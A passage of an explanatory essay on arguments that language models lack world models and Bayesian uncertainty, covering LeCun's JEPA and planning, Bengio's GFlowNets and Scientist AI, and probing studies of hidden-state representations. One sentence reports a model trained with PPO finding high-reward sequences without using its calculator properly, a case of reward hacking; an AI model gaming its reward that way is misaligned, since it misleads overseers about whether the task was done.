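The latent variable also has to carry little information. If z could be any position instead of just "left" or "right", the predictor could copy z without using the road. Every position would then have zero energy, including those on the grass. LeCun calls this collapse, and suggests preventing it by making z discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy.

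### Predicting what matters

A latent variable for every leaf on every tree beside the road would be hopeless. LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of y instead of y itself. One encoder, a network that turns raw data into a representation, converts x into s_x, and another converts y into s_y. A predictor then tries to get s_y from s_x and z, and the energy is its prediction error:

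E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

D measures the distance between the two representations. In the fork example, s_x and s_y might contain the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees and the texture of the pavement. The latent variable z still encodes whether the car goes left or right. So a JEPA can deal with unpredictability both by having its encoders drop irrelevant details and by varying z to cover the relevant possibilities.

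JEPAs can collapse too. If both encoders output the same constant for every input, the predictions are perfect but useless. To avoid this, training aims to make each of the two representations keep as much information as possible about its own input, make s_y easy to predict from s_x, and make z contribute as little as possible. A method called VICReg helps the representations keep information by making each component vary across examples and discouraging components from duplicating one another.

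A JEPA can't easily produce the picture it has made a prediction about, a disadvantage LeCun accepts because the purpose is planning. He would also stack JEPAs so that higher levels make vaguer predictions about the more distant future. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) illustrates this with a cook making crêpes. We can predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs and eventually flip the crêpe, but we can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a moment ahead.

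### Planning as a search for low cost

LeCun (2023) describes "reasoning and planning as energy minimization" in another set of slides. The system estimates the current state of the world, s[0], and proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state after each action,

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

and a cost module gives each predicted state a number for how bad it is. The system adds up the costs, changes the actions to reduce the total, and repeats this until it finds a good sequence. It then carries out only the first action or two, looks at what happened and plans again. Engineers have long controlled machines this way, under the name model-predictive control. What LeCun adds is that the system learns the world model and part of the cost.

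A planner that uses an averaged prediction can make the wrong choice at the fork. Suppose a self-driving car wants to take the right-hand road and can either overtake the car ahead or wait. Waiting carries a penalty of 5. Overtaking carries no penalty if the other car turns left, but a penalty of 100 if it turns right, because the two will collide. If the other car turns left nine times in ten, overtaking has an expected penalty of 10, so it is better to wait. But the average prediction puts the other car 8 metres to the left, well out of the way, so a planner that relied on it would overtake.

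The computation needed to consider every possibility grows quickly. With two possible outcomes at each step, there are more than a million futures after 20 steps. LeCun would therefore search only the promising ones.

LeCun also describes a quicker mode, in which the system acts without simulating anything. A network can learn to act this way by imitating the actions the slow planner chose, so a skill that once took planning becomes automatic. This slightly weakens the argument against language models, because a network that doesn't search when it answers may still have learned from the results of earlier searches. LeCun doesn't apply the point to reasoning models, but they also learn from earlier attempts that succeeded.

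LeCun's 2022 proposal was a research plan, and he was open about what was missing. He gave no mechanism for exploring alternative interpretations, the way people do when they look at a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen as a cube facing either of two ways. He called the module that would divide a task into subgoals the "most mysterious" part of the design. The paper therefore left open how a system would explore interpretations or work out a complex plan, both of which LeCun says language models can't do.

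### Does text have the averaging problem?

Given "At the fork, the car turned", a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each. The software then picks one instead of averaging the two roads, and the next words depend on which it picked.

Dawid and LeCun accept this for single words. Their objection is that it stops working for the next hundred words, because nobody can build a probability distribution over so many possible continuations. But a language model doesn't have to list them. By the chain rule of probability,

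p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

We can calculate the probability of any particular hundred-token continuation by multiplying the hundred token probabilities that the model provides. Sampling one token at a time also draws a whole continuation with the correct probability. But it is infeasible to search all the continuations for the best one, or to add up the probabilities of every answer that recommends, say, a chest scan. Developers have to rely on samples or a partial search for those tasks.

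Dawid and LeCun also object to requiring the probabilities of the next token to add up to one at every step. This holds even after a hopeless opening sentence, so the model continues as if nothing were wrong. A perfect predictor would have given that opening a low probability, but only if it could detect the problem in advance. Reasoning models can also recover by writing that an approach isn't working and starting again.

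The argument is better suited to video, where there is no short list of possible next frames. But averaging is a problem only for video predictors that give a single guess, and LeCun lists several kinds of video generator that avoid it by using latent variables. The main case for JEPA over those generators is that the generators predict details a planner doesn't need.

The 2022 paper also stated that giving a language model a new goal while it runs is "essentially impossible". That claim is out of date, since people now give models new goals whenever they type a request, although typing a goal doesn't guarantee that the model will search for a way to reach it.

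### What an explicit z would still add

An explicit latent variable could keep an answer consistent. For example, a person writing a murder mystery usually decides who did it before starting the first chapter and plants clues accordingly. In LeCun's terms, the writer chooses the latent variable z once and holds it fixed. When a language model writes the story one token at a time, the sampling procedure does not require a culprit to be chosen until the detective names one.

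This makes no difference for a perfect predictor, which by the chain rule would write the same stories, in the same proportions, as an author who chose the culprit first. Each clue changes the probabilities of the suspects, just as "rod" changed those of the two senses of "bank", and the next words follow from the new probabilities. But real predictors are imperfect. Suppose the clues at five points in a story must each indicate either the butler or the doctor, and a very bad model picks one at random each time. All five clues will agree in only one story out of 16. A fixed z would prevent this kind of inconsistency. How much today's models need one depends on whether they already keep to a single interpretation internally, which researchers can test.

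An explicit z would also make alternatives easier to compare. A system whose latent variable can be "pneumonia", "clot" or "strain" can work out how well each explains the symptoms. Twenty answers sampled from a language model may all be different wordings of "pneumonia". A reasoning model can create a sort of explicit z by listing the diagnoses in its text, but nothing forces it to list them or to include the correct one.

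Finally, a planner needs to predict what would happen under each possibility. The car at the fork should wait because of the one case in ten, and a system that had already settled on the most likely case would miss that reason to wait. Similarly, a doctor who thinks a clot is unlikely orders the blood test anyway. A language model could also work through the possibilities in writing, but LeCun's design would make this a routine part of choosing an action.

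### Do errors compound?

LeCun has also made a shorter argument in talks, one that doesn't depend on latent variables. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is still on course at the end is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 500, this comes to about 0.7%. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument and say this exponential decay causes incoherence in long tasks.

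The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that 95% of answers contain no errors and the other 5% have an error rate of 20% per token, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the question. The average error rate is still 1% per token, but 95% of answers are correct.

It also assumes that errors are permanent. Let r be the probability, at each token, that an answer that has gone wrong gets back on course. In a long answer, the probability of being on course at any given point then settles at

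r / (r + e)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, that is about 91%, and it doesn't keep falling as the answer gets longer. A model that checks its arithmetic, runs its code or rereads its argument can have a fairly high r. Many so-called errors do no harm, because there are usually several good ways to word a sentence.

The argument still serves as a warning about cases where r, the rate at which models notice and repair their errors, is close to zero. A model that makes a mistake because of a false belief may well check its work against the same belief, and an agent can't take back an email it has already sent. The right thing to measure is r, which the formula sets to zero.

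LeCun's own planner has a similar problem. It feeds each predicted state back into the world model to get the next one, so small mistakes can grow over a long simulation. The planner can correct for this by observing the real world after each action and planning again. Language models can get the same sort of feedback from a harness that returns error messages and test results.

### A game called FLUX

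Alaswad and colleagues have tried to test the case for world models directly. They propose "latent dynamics inference", which treats text as partial evidence about a hidden state and how it changes. A system would read "He dropped the glass, and it shattered" and infer an intact glass in someone's hand, the release, and then a broken glass on the floor. They accept that language models already represent some of this, but object that next-token training doesn't require those representations to be consistent or to change in the right way after an action.

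For the test, they invented a game called FLUX. It starts with a row of five numbers: 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Two players take turns doubling or halving a number, rounding down, and any number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left, and the other, the Amplifier, wins if the total goes above 20. If nobody has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

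A language model turned the written rules into a simulator. The researchers then trained an agent in it over 30,000 games using Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that here builds a table rating each move in each position. Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, played this agent 100 times in each role. The language models had the rules and saw the current board every turn.

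The trained agent won 79% of the games and the language models won about 11%. Alaswad and colleagues say invalid moves account for the remaining 10%, although they also write that a random legal move replaced each invalid one. The language models pushed the total towards 20 when that helped their opponent, picked numbers that had already disappeared, and missed losses two turns away. Alaswad and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the models' lack of a persistent, updated internal state.

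That explanation doesn't fit the set-up very well. The models could see the board on every turn, so they didn't have to remember it, only read and add up at most five numbers. The trained agent had also played 30,000 practice games, while the models had played none. Its table already contains a value for each move, so it can play in what LeCun calls the quick mode, without simulating the future.

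The baseline games make the result even harder to interpret. Alaswad and colleagues also wrote a simple player that looked only one move ahead. As the Amplifier, it beat the trained agent in all 1,000 games. The language models won about 13% of their games in the same role, not much better than the roughly 10% won by a player that moved at random. They played very badly, but they could have won without long-range planning. Alaswad and colleagues call the depth of look-ahead "the decisive factor", citing the trained agent's perfect record as the Amplifier against the simple player. But the simple player's record was also perfect when it was the Amplifier against the trained agent, which suggests that the role is just much easier.

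Alaswad and colleagues present FLUX as an illustration and say that one small game with a fully visible board can't establish a general difference between language models and world models. The three language models are also old by now, and GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current ones might do better. A better experiment would let a current model use the simulator during play, since a language model wrote it, or give the model practice games too.

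### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now has a company, AMI Labs, to pursue world models. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in backing. LeCun still thinks that large language models are a dead end, and he explained why at a conference in July, which Dina (2026) covered for The Next Web in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The same month, his colleague Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate raw data, according to *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, 雷峰网's Chinese-language report from a machine-learning conference.

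The research results so far are mixed. Tech Times described a set of preprints from LeCun's circle in late May as offering a proof in favour of JEPA's training target and evidence that current models "stay brittle". A sound training target supports the theory, but a planner also needs a world model that works in situations it wasn't trained on.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that the goal of building a "world model" is clear, and says the term has come to stand for whatever today's AI lacks (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*). Researchers don't know which parts of the world such a model has to cover, or whether an internal model of physical reality would lead to general intelligence. She still thinks language models make many mistakes when they reason about space and physical situations.

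AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. But in September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and wasn't discussing its product plans publicly, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

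## The case that models lack Bayesian uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, also wants AI systems to build a model of the world. Unlike LeCun, who is content to rank possibilities by energy, Bengio wants a probability for each explanation, calculated using Bayesian statistics. He worries that a network can settle on one explanation when the evidence supports several, and then give confident answers based on it.

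### Two coins

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data D is proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

p(h|D) ∝ p(D|h) · p(h)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data came in, and p(D|h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. We multiply the two for each hypothesis and then divide every product by the total, so that the results add up to one. To predict something new, y, we average over all the hypotheses, as we did over the two senses of "bank", instead of trusting the best one:

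p(y|D) = Σ_h p(y|h) · p(h|D)

Suppose we know that one coin is fair, and a second comes from a machine that makes coins of every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, in equal numbers. On the first toss, either coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, so no amount of tossing will reduce it. Much of the uncertainty about the machine's coin is epistemic, because we could learn its bias by tossing it.

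Now suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads next time, although anyone less than certain that it was fair should start to wonder. For the machine's coin, let θ be the probability of heads. Ten heads in a row then have probability θ¹⁰. All values of θ were equally likely at the start, so the posterior is proportional to θ¹⁰. The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is 1/11, so we multiply by 11 to make the total one. Averaging the prediction over every θ gives

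P(heads next) = ∫₀¹ θ · 11θ¹⁰ dθ = 11/12

or about 92%. If we trusted only the best-fitting hypothesis, θ = 1, we would be certain of heads, which is far too confident after ten tosses.

The distinction also affects whether more evidence is worth gathering. If we watch one toss of the machine's coin and guess that the next will be the same, we'll be right two times in three instead of one in two. Watching the fair coin doesn't improve our guess. A doctor considering another test faces a similar decision, and a probability of 50% isn't enough to tell her whether the test would help.

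A language model's probability of 50% for the word "heads" is ambiguous in the same way. But ordinary next-token training can, in principle, teach a network to treat the two coins correctly. Suppose the training text contains records of many coins from the machine. When a record begins with ten heads, the next toss is heads 11 times out of 12, so the network predicts best by giving "heads" a probability of 11/12. The network can do this without containing Bayes' rule or a list of biases. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real models behave this way.

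This works because the text contains many coins. It works less well for a question with only one answer and little evidence, such as whether a particular new drug damages the liver. For such a question, the network needs to be uncertain about which theory fits everything it has read. Bengio's argument is mainly about that kind of uncertainty.

### Settling on one explanation

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider two explanations that fit the data equally well, only one of which predicts that an action will be harmful. Say one puts the probability of harm at 60% and the other at zero. A Bayesian who finds them equally likely will average them and get 30%. A network trained in the usual way may learn either explanation and output 60% or zero. Its training score will be the same in both cases, so training doesn't push it towards the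 average.

Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If a diagnosis of pneumonia earns a reward of 6, a clot 3 and a strain 1, a model that always answers "pneumonia" averages 6. A model that answers in proportion to the rewards, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, averages only 4.6, so training to maximise reward will move it towards always answering "pneumonia". Bengio and colleagues would rather train a system to match the rewards than to maximise them, because matching keeps every explanation that has some support.

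Their practical reason is that instructions are ambiguous. If a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list, one reading allows the system to turn patients away. A system that has settled on that reading will not detect a problem, but one that weighs several readings can reject an action because it would be dangerous under some of the plausible ones.

The argument shows that standard training permits overconfidence, but not that it always produces it, because a model can score equally well by settling on one explanation or by keeping a mixture of several. Bengio and colleagues say that some variants of the standard methods, which reward a model for keeping its outputs varied, push it to cover all the plausible explanations. The fault they describe therefore comes from how developers train the network, and a language model trained differently might not have it.

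Their Bayesian alternative also needs a source for its prior. They favour simple theories, and halve a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, much as Legg and Hutter weighted their environments. A theory that takes ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the language we write the theories in, and they acknowledge that the choice of language is an important open question. Two perfect Bayesians using different languages could disagree after seeing the same limited evidence.

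### Sampling explanations in proportion

Bayes' rule is hard to apply in practice because it requires a sum over every hypothesis. If a hypothesis can be any paragraph of English, nobody can compute that sum.

Bengio's group developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to get around this problem. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a sentence one token at a time. It is trained to generate each finished object with probability proportional to a reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples explanations from the posterior.

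It can learn to do this without ever computing the total, because the total cancels when we compare two explanations. Suppose "pneumonia" has a reward of 6 and "pneumonia and a strained muscle" has a reward of 2. After writing "pneumonia", the network can stop or go on. Its probabilities are right if

P(go on and then stop) / P(stop now) = 2/6

so, if these are the only two options, it should stop 75% of the time. Training penalises the network whenever the ratio is off, and does the same for many other pairs of shorter and longer texts. If the penalty reaches zero everywhere, every explanation has the right probability.

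In amortised inference, the heavy computation happens during training, after which the network can produce a sample quickly. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) explains the idea with a simpler case, in which a network is trained with a squared-error penalty to predict a quantity that depends partly on unobserved variables. The best prediction is the average over the possible values of those variables, so one pass through the network replaces a sum that could have billions of terms. The same averaging put LeCun's predicted car on the grass. It is a bad way to predict one car's position, but it is what we want when the target is itself an average.

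### GFlowNets and language models in 2023

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, 2023) applied the method to language models. It treated a chain of reasoning as a latent variable Z between a question X and an answer Y. In one example, X is "The cat was hungry", Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and a likely Z is "She ate a mouse". The reward for a Z was the probability that the original language model gave to the whole text XZY. Training on this reward aims to make the model sample each Z in proportion to how well it connects the question to the answer.

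In the first test, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, strongly favoured some numbers over others when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100.

Hu and colleagues then tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and rewarded every valid number equally. The model learned to give valid numbers but still gave some more often than others, because a more even spread would not have earned more reward. After GFlowNet training, its answers were spread almost perfectly evenly.

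A harder test used addition and subtraction. The model could use a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so it had to break each sum into steps. It trained on 1,000 problems with answers, plus 50 with the steps written out, and none of them had more than four numbers. Its accuracy on new problems was as follows.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
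| Supervised training on worked steps | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did badly partly because the reward was poor. The original model couldn't distinguish good reasoning from bad, and PPO found sequences that earned high rewards without using the calculator properly. The GFlowNet spread probability across more sequences, so the poor reward harmed it less. This is good evidence that sampling in proportion to a faulty reward is safer than maximising it, but weaker evidence about today's reasoning models, whose developers often reward final answers that a program has checked.

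The advantage also depended on the amount of labelled data. When sorting film-review sentences into facts and opinions, the GFlowNet scored 71.4% with ten labelled examples, against 64.3% for supervised training. With 50 examples, supervised training was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%.

Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than six billion weights, though they expected the results to hold for bigger ones. *Proof Flow* (2024) applied the method to formal proofs. A more basic limit is that the method improves how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't change the knowledge itself. Hu and colleagues say it therefore doesn't address hallucination or miscalibration. If the original model assigns a high probability to a false explanation, the GFlowNet will sample it often.

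The experiment shows that a language model can learn to sample from something close to a posterior while generating one token at a time. This is evidence against the view that the architecture makes such sampling impossible.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger proposal, set out in the 2025 paper, is a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by their posterior probabilities. Its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the system would output a probability of 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

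The two parts are separate because a theory can be much shorter than the calculations needed to use it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. Similarly, the inference machine could practise on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues think this would take much less real data than training a language model, which has to learn its answers directly from text.

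AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have generally done worse when the system had to learn its own world model. A wrong world model can generate any number of wrong examples, and a planner will look for "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They hope to prevent this by having the system consider several theories at once. But researchers had so far tried the necessary methods only on short theories in narrow fields, and nobody had shown that they would scale.

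The proposal is mainly about safety. Bengio and colleagues want a system with no goals of its own that can estimate whether another AI's actions would cause harm. They write that language models "demonstrate some level of general intelligence", and they don't argue that the models can't be generally intelligent. An argument that AGI requires Bayesian uncertainty needs the further premise that either people's general intelligence or important tasks depend on it.

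*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest technical version. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer generates other statements that might bear on the answer, and the system averages the Predictor's estimates over them. The system still treats reasoning as a latent variable, as Hu and colleagues did, but the Predictor now also estimates the probability that each step is true.

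The new version also treats most text as evidence about what somebody said. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new drug works. Its maker will issue an enthusiastic press release 90% of the time if the drug works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After reading the press release, a Bayesian should put the probability that the drug works at

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63

or about 14%. A model that only learned to continue press releases would learn to write that the drug works. To prevent this, the training data would record "the company said the drug works" as a fact and leave "the drug works" as a latent variable with a probability to estimate.

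Bengio and colleagues have specified what this labelling must achieve but not given a complete algorithm for it. Their claims about accuracy also hold only as data and computing power grow without limit. For a real system, they suggest using safety margins and refusing to answer when the uncertainty is large. Developers could add the same sensible precautions to a language model, provided its stated uncertainty was reliable.

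In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for the project, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that critics expect the approach to be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it may come too late to matter. Until there is a product to test, the case for Scientist AI rests on theory and on small experiments like those of Hu and colleagues.

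### Whether to settle or go to trial

In Mind Matters' *Why LLMs (chatbots) Won’t Lead to Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gary Smith calls uncertainty the biggest obstacle to AGI and says that people seldom discuss it. He argues that most important decisions, such as which applicant to hire or whether to settle a lawsuit, involve uncertainty.

Whether to settle the lawsuit depends on the probability of winning. Suppose the other side offers $40,000 to settle, and a trial would cost $10,000 and bring in $100,000 if we won. With a 60% chance of winning, the trial is worth $50,000 on average and we should refuse the offer. With a 40% chance, it is worth $30,000 and we should accept. No formula gives the right probability, because no other case is quite the same. Smith says people in such situations use subjective probabilities, which they form by weighing many kinds of information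 themselves. He sees "no conceivable way" for a language model to generate probabilities that fit its user's beliefs.

Smith is right that the decision depends on the probability, but it's less clear why a model couldn't supply one. A good lawyer gives an independent estimate rather than reproducing the client's beliefs about the case, and asks what the client knows and wants. Smith says a system that had to ask its users for probabilities wouldn't be AGI, but asking for some of the relevant information seems compatible with intelligence. He also concedes that people often can't state precise probabilities or explain how they reached a decision.

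Some recent evidence counts against the stronger claim that models have nothing like a subjective probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that a single inferred belief predicts the decisions of highly capable models well, and those of weaker models much less well. It doesn't show that those beliefs are well calibrated. Smith would need to compare uncertainty with the other obstacles to show that it is the *biggest*, and he doesn't.

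### Do people meet the standard?

People can't do exact Bayesian inference either. If a patient might have any combination of 300 conditions, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations to consider, and real doctors consider only a handful. Bengio and colleagues use wet grass to make the same point about computers. We can fairly easily say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but we have to consider snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet.

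People also get small problems wrong. In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so the answer is about 2%. Only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. A definition of general intelligence that required correct Bayesian reasoning would exclude most of the people in this study.

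Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes the opposite view of brains. He says that animals are known to do Bayesian inference on what they see and hear, and that evolution favours it because it gives the greatest possible fitness. Both findings could be true, since someone who fails the disease problem may still combine sight and sound very well when catching a ball. The evolutionary argument is less convincing. Evolution only has to produce a method that is good enough, and the best possible one, like AIXI, may need more computation than any real brain can do.

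If Worden is right about perception, brains do approximately Bayesian inference with networks of cells that nobody designed to follow Bayes' rule. The lack of an explicit Bayesian component would then be only weak evidence that a language model can't do the same. To find out whether it does, we would have to look at how its predictions change with the evidence.

There is a classic argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and Frank Ramsey made a version of it in 1926. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. They will have spent $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1. But the argument only shows that inconsistent beliefs can be exploited, and most people hold some without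 being ruined by them. Consistent beliefs can also be badly wrong.

So exact Bayesian reasoning looks like an ideal that general intelligence can fall short of. The weaker requirement that a system learn from evidence is harder to dismiss. After ten heads from the machine's coin, someone who puts the chance of another at 80% has made a small mistake, but someone who still says 50% has failed to learn anything. A system that often failed to learn in this way would order the wrong tests, give bad legal advice, and not ask for help when it needed to, as Morris and colleagues require of an AGI. It would fail a performance definition of AGI even if that definition didn't require Bayes' rule.

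## Do models keep several interpretations in play?

LeCun and Bengio both want AI systems to keep several explanations open until the evidence decides between them. Whether language models already do this is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied both the models' internal workings and the text they produce to answer it.

People often confuse three claims about whether models keep several interpretations in play. A model might represent the alternatives internally, so that its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text) carry information about more than one reading. It might be able to list the alternatives when asked. Or it might act on them unprompted, for example by checking which kind of bank a user means before giving directions. One ability doesn't guarantee the others. A person who can list two meanings of "bank" may still not notice in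 conversation that the speaker meant the other one.

Good evidence that a model internally represents several interpretations must pass three tests. First, researchers should be able to read the latent variable from the model's activations. Second, changing that variable should change the output in the expected way, since a network can contain information it never uses. Third, the activations should give some weight to each interpretation until the text rules it out.

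### A board the network never saw

The method comes from experiments with the board game Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a GPT-style network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The training data didn't include the board, but the legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the arrangement of the discs is a latent variable that would help the network predict them.

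The researchers then trained a probe, a separate model that predicts what is on each square from the network's activations, and it recovered the board. When they edited the activations to match a different board, the network's moves changed to fit that board, at least in some situations.

A probe can give misleading results because it may learn to solve the problem itself instead of reading the network's solution. The Communications of the ACM article *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes how Charles Jin, a PhD student at MIT, checked for this in a model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot. Jin changed the meanings of the robot's commands. If the probe had been doing the tracking itself, it should have adapted to the new meanings. It didn't, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot's position and direction.

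Simple probes are also less likely to compute the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network's activations. The first Othello study got its best results from fairly complex probes. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was enough if the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". They could then control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

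The Othello results pass the first two tests but can't pass the third, because the moves so far determine the board completely and leave no uncertainty for the network to represent.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a machine outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1 with equal chance, and repeats this sequence forever. Someone who starts watching partway through should give each of the three steps a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is a 1, the machine was either at the "1" step, which always produces a 1, or at the random step, which does so half the time. The "1" step is therefore twice as likely, so the next digit has a 2/3 chance of being the random one and a 1/3 chance of being the fixed 0.

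If the next digit is a 0, the random step has contributed 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and the fixed step 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, so the two possibilities are now equally likely. The general rule for updating the belief state η after seeing a token x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states. Each entry in the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in one state emits x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, which is the total that Bayes' rule divides by.

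After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it was before the observer had seen anything. But if another 0 follows "10", the digit after it is certain to be a 1, whereas if the first digit the observer sees is a 0, the digit after it is a 1 only two times in three. A network that predicts the whole sequence well has to distinguish these two situations, even though they call for the same prediction of the next digit.

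Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this machine as an illustration and ran their experiments on two harder ones. One has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. A belief about it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the beliefs of an ideal observer form a fractal, an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The network saw only the letters. For each input, the researchers calculated the ideal belief b and used linear regression to find the W and c that best recovered it from the activations a:

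b ≈ Wa + c

The recovered points formed the same fractal. A formula fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting procedure hadn't created the pattern by itself.

The other machine has 36 possible beliefs, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the ideal beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered ones, while differences in next-token predictions explained only 31%. So the network kept information about the future that it didn't need to predict the next token.

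This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a belief state without anyone building one in. Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the networks use it to do Bayesian updating. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later found that attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, carry out a partial version of the updating. The heads process tokens in parallel, while the ideal observer processes them one at a time.

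### A hidden variable in ordinary English

The machines in those experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, write 400,000 short texts, and nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. A new network with 110 million weights then learned from the text alone.

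An ideal observer who knew exactly how the nudging worked could name the current direction 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new network was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The probe also explained 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's probabilities.

Jerpelea trained a second network on texts in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Its probe still explained 41% when tested on the original texts. Most of the tracking therefore seems to come from recognising how each direction affects the words, and a smaller part from learning which direction tends to follow which. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in a text, when knowing the order doesn't help. These results come from reading the activations, so they don't show how much the network's predictions depend on them.

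### After the politician signed the bill

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report the experiment that comes closest to passing all three tests on ordinary sentences. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of the next clause. Linguists call such sentences garden-path sentences because most readers start with the wrong interpretation.

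Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into components that people can often interpret. Some components respond to grammatical objects, which fits the first reading, and others to subjects, which fits the second. In Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million weights, more than half of the components they had identified for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences. A separate probe for grammatical structure also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer except the last.

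They then switched the object components off and the subject components on, and adjusted the components that mark the end of a clause. The model's preference flipped from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random components did nothing. The components they studied clearly affect the model's behaviour, but account for only part of it.

The readings didn't seem to last, though. People who read "The boy fed the chicken smiled" often say afterwards that the boy fed the chicken, when somebody fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma-2-2B answered follow-up questions about two types of garden-path sentence correctly 83% and 71% of the time, but the components that had separated the two readings played almost no part in its answers. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent an ambiguity, but leave open whether they recognise it by treating the readings as competing interpretations.

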